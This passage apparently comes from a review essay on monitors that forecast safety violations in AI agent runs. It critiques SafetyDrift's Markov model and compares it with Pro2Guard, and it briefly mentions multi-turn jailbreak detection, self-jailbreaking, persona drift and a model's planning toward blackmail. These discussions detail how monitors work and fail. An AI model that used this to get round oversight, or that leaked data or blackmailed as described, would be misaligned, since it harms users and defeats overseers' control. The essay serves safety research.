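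The remaining signal may reflect which model was replying more than how the conversation developed. Attacks succeeded at very different rates against the four target models, from 48% to 81%, so a classifier could beat chance by recognising each model's style. The test also included no ordinary conversations, so it doesn't show whether the method would distinguish an attack from a normal discussion. At six turns, only about 30% of the classifier's alarms were correct. Random alarms would have been correct about 22% of the time, because that share of the conversations ended in a successful attack.

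If the harmful runs in a comparison are systematically shorter or longer than the harmless ones, a monitor can appear to detect growing risk when it is only measuring length.

### SafetyDrift: a Markov model of agent runs

An agent can cause harm through a series of steps that each look acceptable. For example, it might read customer records, write a summary and email the file to someone outside the company, which together may leak private data. In *SAFETYDRIFT*, Dhodapkar and Pishori (2026) tried to predict such violations from an agent's earlier steps.

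Their system describes the run so far with three properties:

- Data exposure is the most sensitive data the agent has accessed, on a scale of five levels from none to passwords and other credentials.
- Tool escalation is the most powerful type of tool it has used, on a scale of four levels from reading to network access.
- Reversibility has three levels and describes whether the agent's actions can be undone.

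The first two can never go down during a run. Twelve rules convert the 60 possible combinations into five risk levels: safe, mild, elevated, critical and violated. A run counts as violated once the agent has accessed sensitive data or credentials, used the network, and done something irreversible.

The researchers then modeled the risk level as a Markov chain, assuming that the next level depends only on the current one. They used 285 runs of Claude Sonnet on simulated office and technical tasks to estimate the probability of each transition. Each row of the table gives the probabilities of the next level, given the current one.

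| Current level | Safe | Mild | Elevated | Critical | Violated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 54% | 32% | 14% | 0 | 0 |
| Mild | 0 | 74% | 13% | under 1% | 13% |
| Elevated | 0 | 0 | 81% | 12% | 7% |
| Critical | 0 | 0 | 0 | 93% | 7% |
| Violated | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |

If P is this matrix, the entry in row i and the last column of P^h is the probability that a run now at level i will be in violation within h steps. For example, the probability of avoiding a violation for five steps from the critical level is 0.93^5, or about 70%, so the risk is about 30%. From the mild level, the published figure is 46%.

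Oddly, the mild level is more dangerous than the critical one. Dhodapkar and Pishori explain that runs at the mild level come disproportionately from communication tasks, all of which ended in a violation. The type of task therefore adds a great deal of information about what will happen later in a run, beyond what the current level provides.

### Will every agent eventually violate safety?

The paper also calculates the probability that a run will ever reach a violation. Let Q be the part of the matrix with the first four levels as both rows and columns, and let R be the column of moves into violation. The eventual probabilities, called absorption probabilities, are

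B = (I − Q)^−1 R

where I is the identity matrix. From the critical level, the calculation reduces to 0.07 / (1 − 0.93), which is 1. The result is 1 from every other level as well. Dhodapkar and Pishori conclude that every agent will eventually violate safety if left unsupervised.

This conclusion follows from the model's design. The risk level can't fall, every level can eventually lead to a violation, and the chain has no state for a finished task. A run can leave the critical level only through a violation. If agents at that level also finished their task 7% of the time at each step, the eventual probability of a violation would be 0.07 / (0.07 + 0.07), or 50%. In the data, 171 of 357 runs ended without a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori note that agents normally complete their tasks and stop, and they base their monitor on the risk over a limited number of steps.

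They also fitted a separate matrix for each type of task and looked for points of no return, defined as levels from which the probability of a violation within five steps exceeds 85%. Only communication tasks had any, with a probability of 85.1% from the mild level and 96.9% from the elevated level. In data-handling tasks, the probability was between 56% and 67% from every level, and in system administration and debugging it stayed below 5%.

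"Point of no return" is a misleading name for these levels. All 100 communication runs ended in a violation, so on this evidence the outcome was certain before the agent took its first step. Reaching the mild level showed only that the violation was close.

### Does the monitor do better than the type of task?

The monitor looks up the five-step risk for the current level and type of task, and raises an alarm when that risk exceeds a threshold. On 72 test runs, it detected 94.7% of violations with a false-alarm rate of 11.8%. Its warnings came 3.7 steps early on average.

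A much simpler rule is to flag all communication and data-handling runs before they start. The published totals show how this rule would perform on all 357 runs.

| Type of task | Runs | Violations | Safe runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Data handling | 100 | 80 | 20 |
| System administration | 90 | 4 | 86 |
| Debugging | 67 | 2 | 65 |

The rule would catch 180 of the 186 violations and raise 20 false alarms on 171 safe runs.

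| Method | Violations caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Flag by type of task, all runs | 180 of 186 (96.8%) | 20 of 171 (11.7%) |
| SafetyDrift's monitor, test runs | 36 of 38 (94.7%) | 4 of 34 (11.8%) |
| Language-model judge, test runs | 20 of 38 (52.6%) | 13 of 34 (38.2%) |
| Keyword search, test runs | 17 of 38 (44.7%) | 19 of 34 (55.9%) |

The rule and the monitor perform almost identically. If the test set contains a fifth of the runs of each type and outcome, as the researchers' way of splitting the data suggests, the rule would have about 36 catches and four false alarms on it too. These totals can't prove that the monitor flagged the same runs as the rule. But a second version of the monitor, which also used the previous risk level, got exactly the same results as the first, which would be expected if the monitor's flags depended almost entirely on the type of task.

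The comparison with the language-model judge is therefore uneven. The judge had to say whether the current action was a violation, which is boundary detection, and it was not given the violation rates for each type of task. A fairer test would compare runs of the same type, but only data handling had a useful mix of outcomes, and the test set would contain about four safe runs of that type.

The labels are also a problem because they depend on which tools and files the agent used. An email sent after the agent read sensitive data can count as a violation even if the email contains none of that data. An agent told to read client files and email a summary, for example, would almost certainly be counted as committing a violation. Dhodapkar and Pishori acknowledge that this way of labeling may inflate the violation rate in communication tasks.

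Pro2Guard, an earlier monitor, also uses a Markov chain. Wang, Poskitt and colleagues (2025) have since renamed it ProbGuard, but it is unrelated to the ProbGuard that reads token probabilities. Experts choose yes-or-no properties, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. The monitor learns how often runs move between combinations of these properties and estimates the probability that a run will stay safe. When that probability falls below a threshold, the monitor can stop the agent or add a warning to its prompt.

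In simulated household tasks, the warnings reduced unsafe behaviour by 65% and kept 80% of the original task completion. A strict setting that stopped the agent reduced unsafe behaviour by 94%, but the agent completed fewer tasks. These results show practical value more clearly than a detection rate does, because they include the effect of interruptions on task completion. They don't show how much the forecast contributed, since each warning also reminded the agent of the safety rule. In the driving tests, the monitor warned of some traffic violations more than ten seconds ahead, but the driving system was not a language model, so those results aren't evidence for or against self-conditioning.

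### Which of these effects resemble a cascade?

The reasoning that stayed biased after its hint was removed works most like a token-level cascade, because the model's earlier text alone carried the bias forward. The planning sentences in the blackmail scenario are closer in subject matter. Removing them changed how often the model chose a harmful action, although the researchers studied only reasoning that had already led to a harmful action. Self-jailbreaking probably works in a similar way, but in models that were likely to comply from the start.

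The evidence suggests that persona drift has several causes. A model can drift while talking to itself, without a user, so its own output is a plausible cause, but the weakening influence of the system prompt could produce the same result. When a user steers a conversation towards harm, the user's new messages raise the risk directly. The model's earlier concessions may raise it further, but *PsychoPass* doesn't separate the two effects.

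In an agent run, an earlier action can make a later one dangerous without making it more likely, which has no close equivalent in a short response. For example, an agent that reads a confidential file may be no more likely to send an email, especially if the task asked for one from the beginning, but the email could now reveal what was in the file. Risk can therefore accumulate even if the agent's choices don't influence one another at all. Keeping confidential files away from an agent that has to send email would prevent this kind of harm without any need to predict it.
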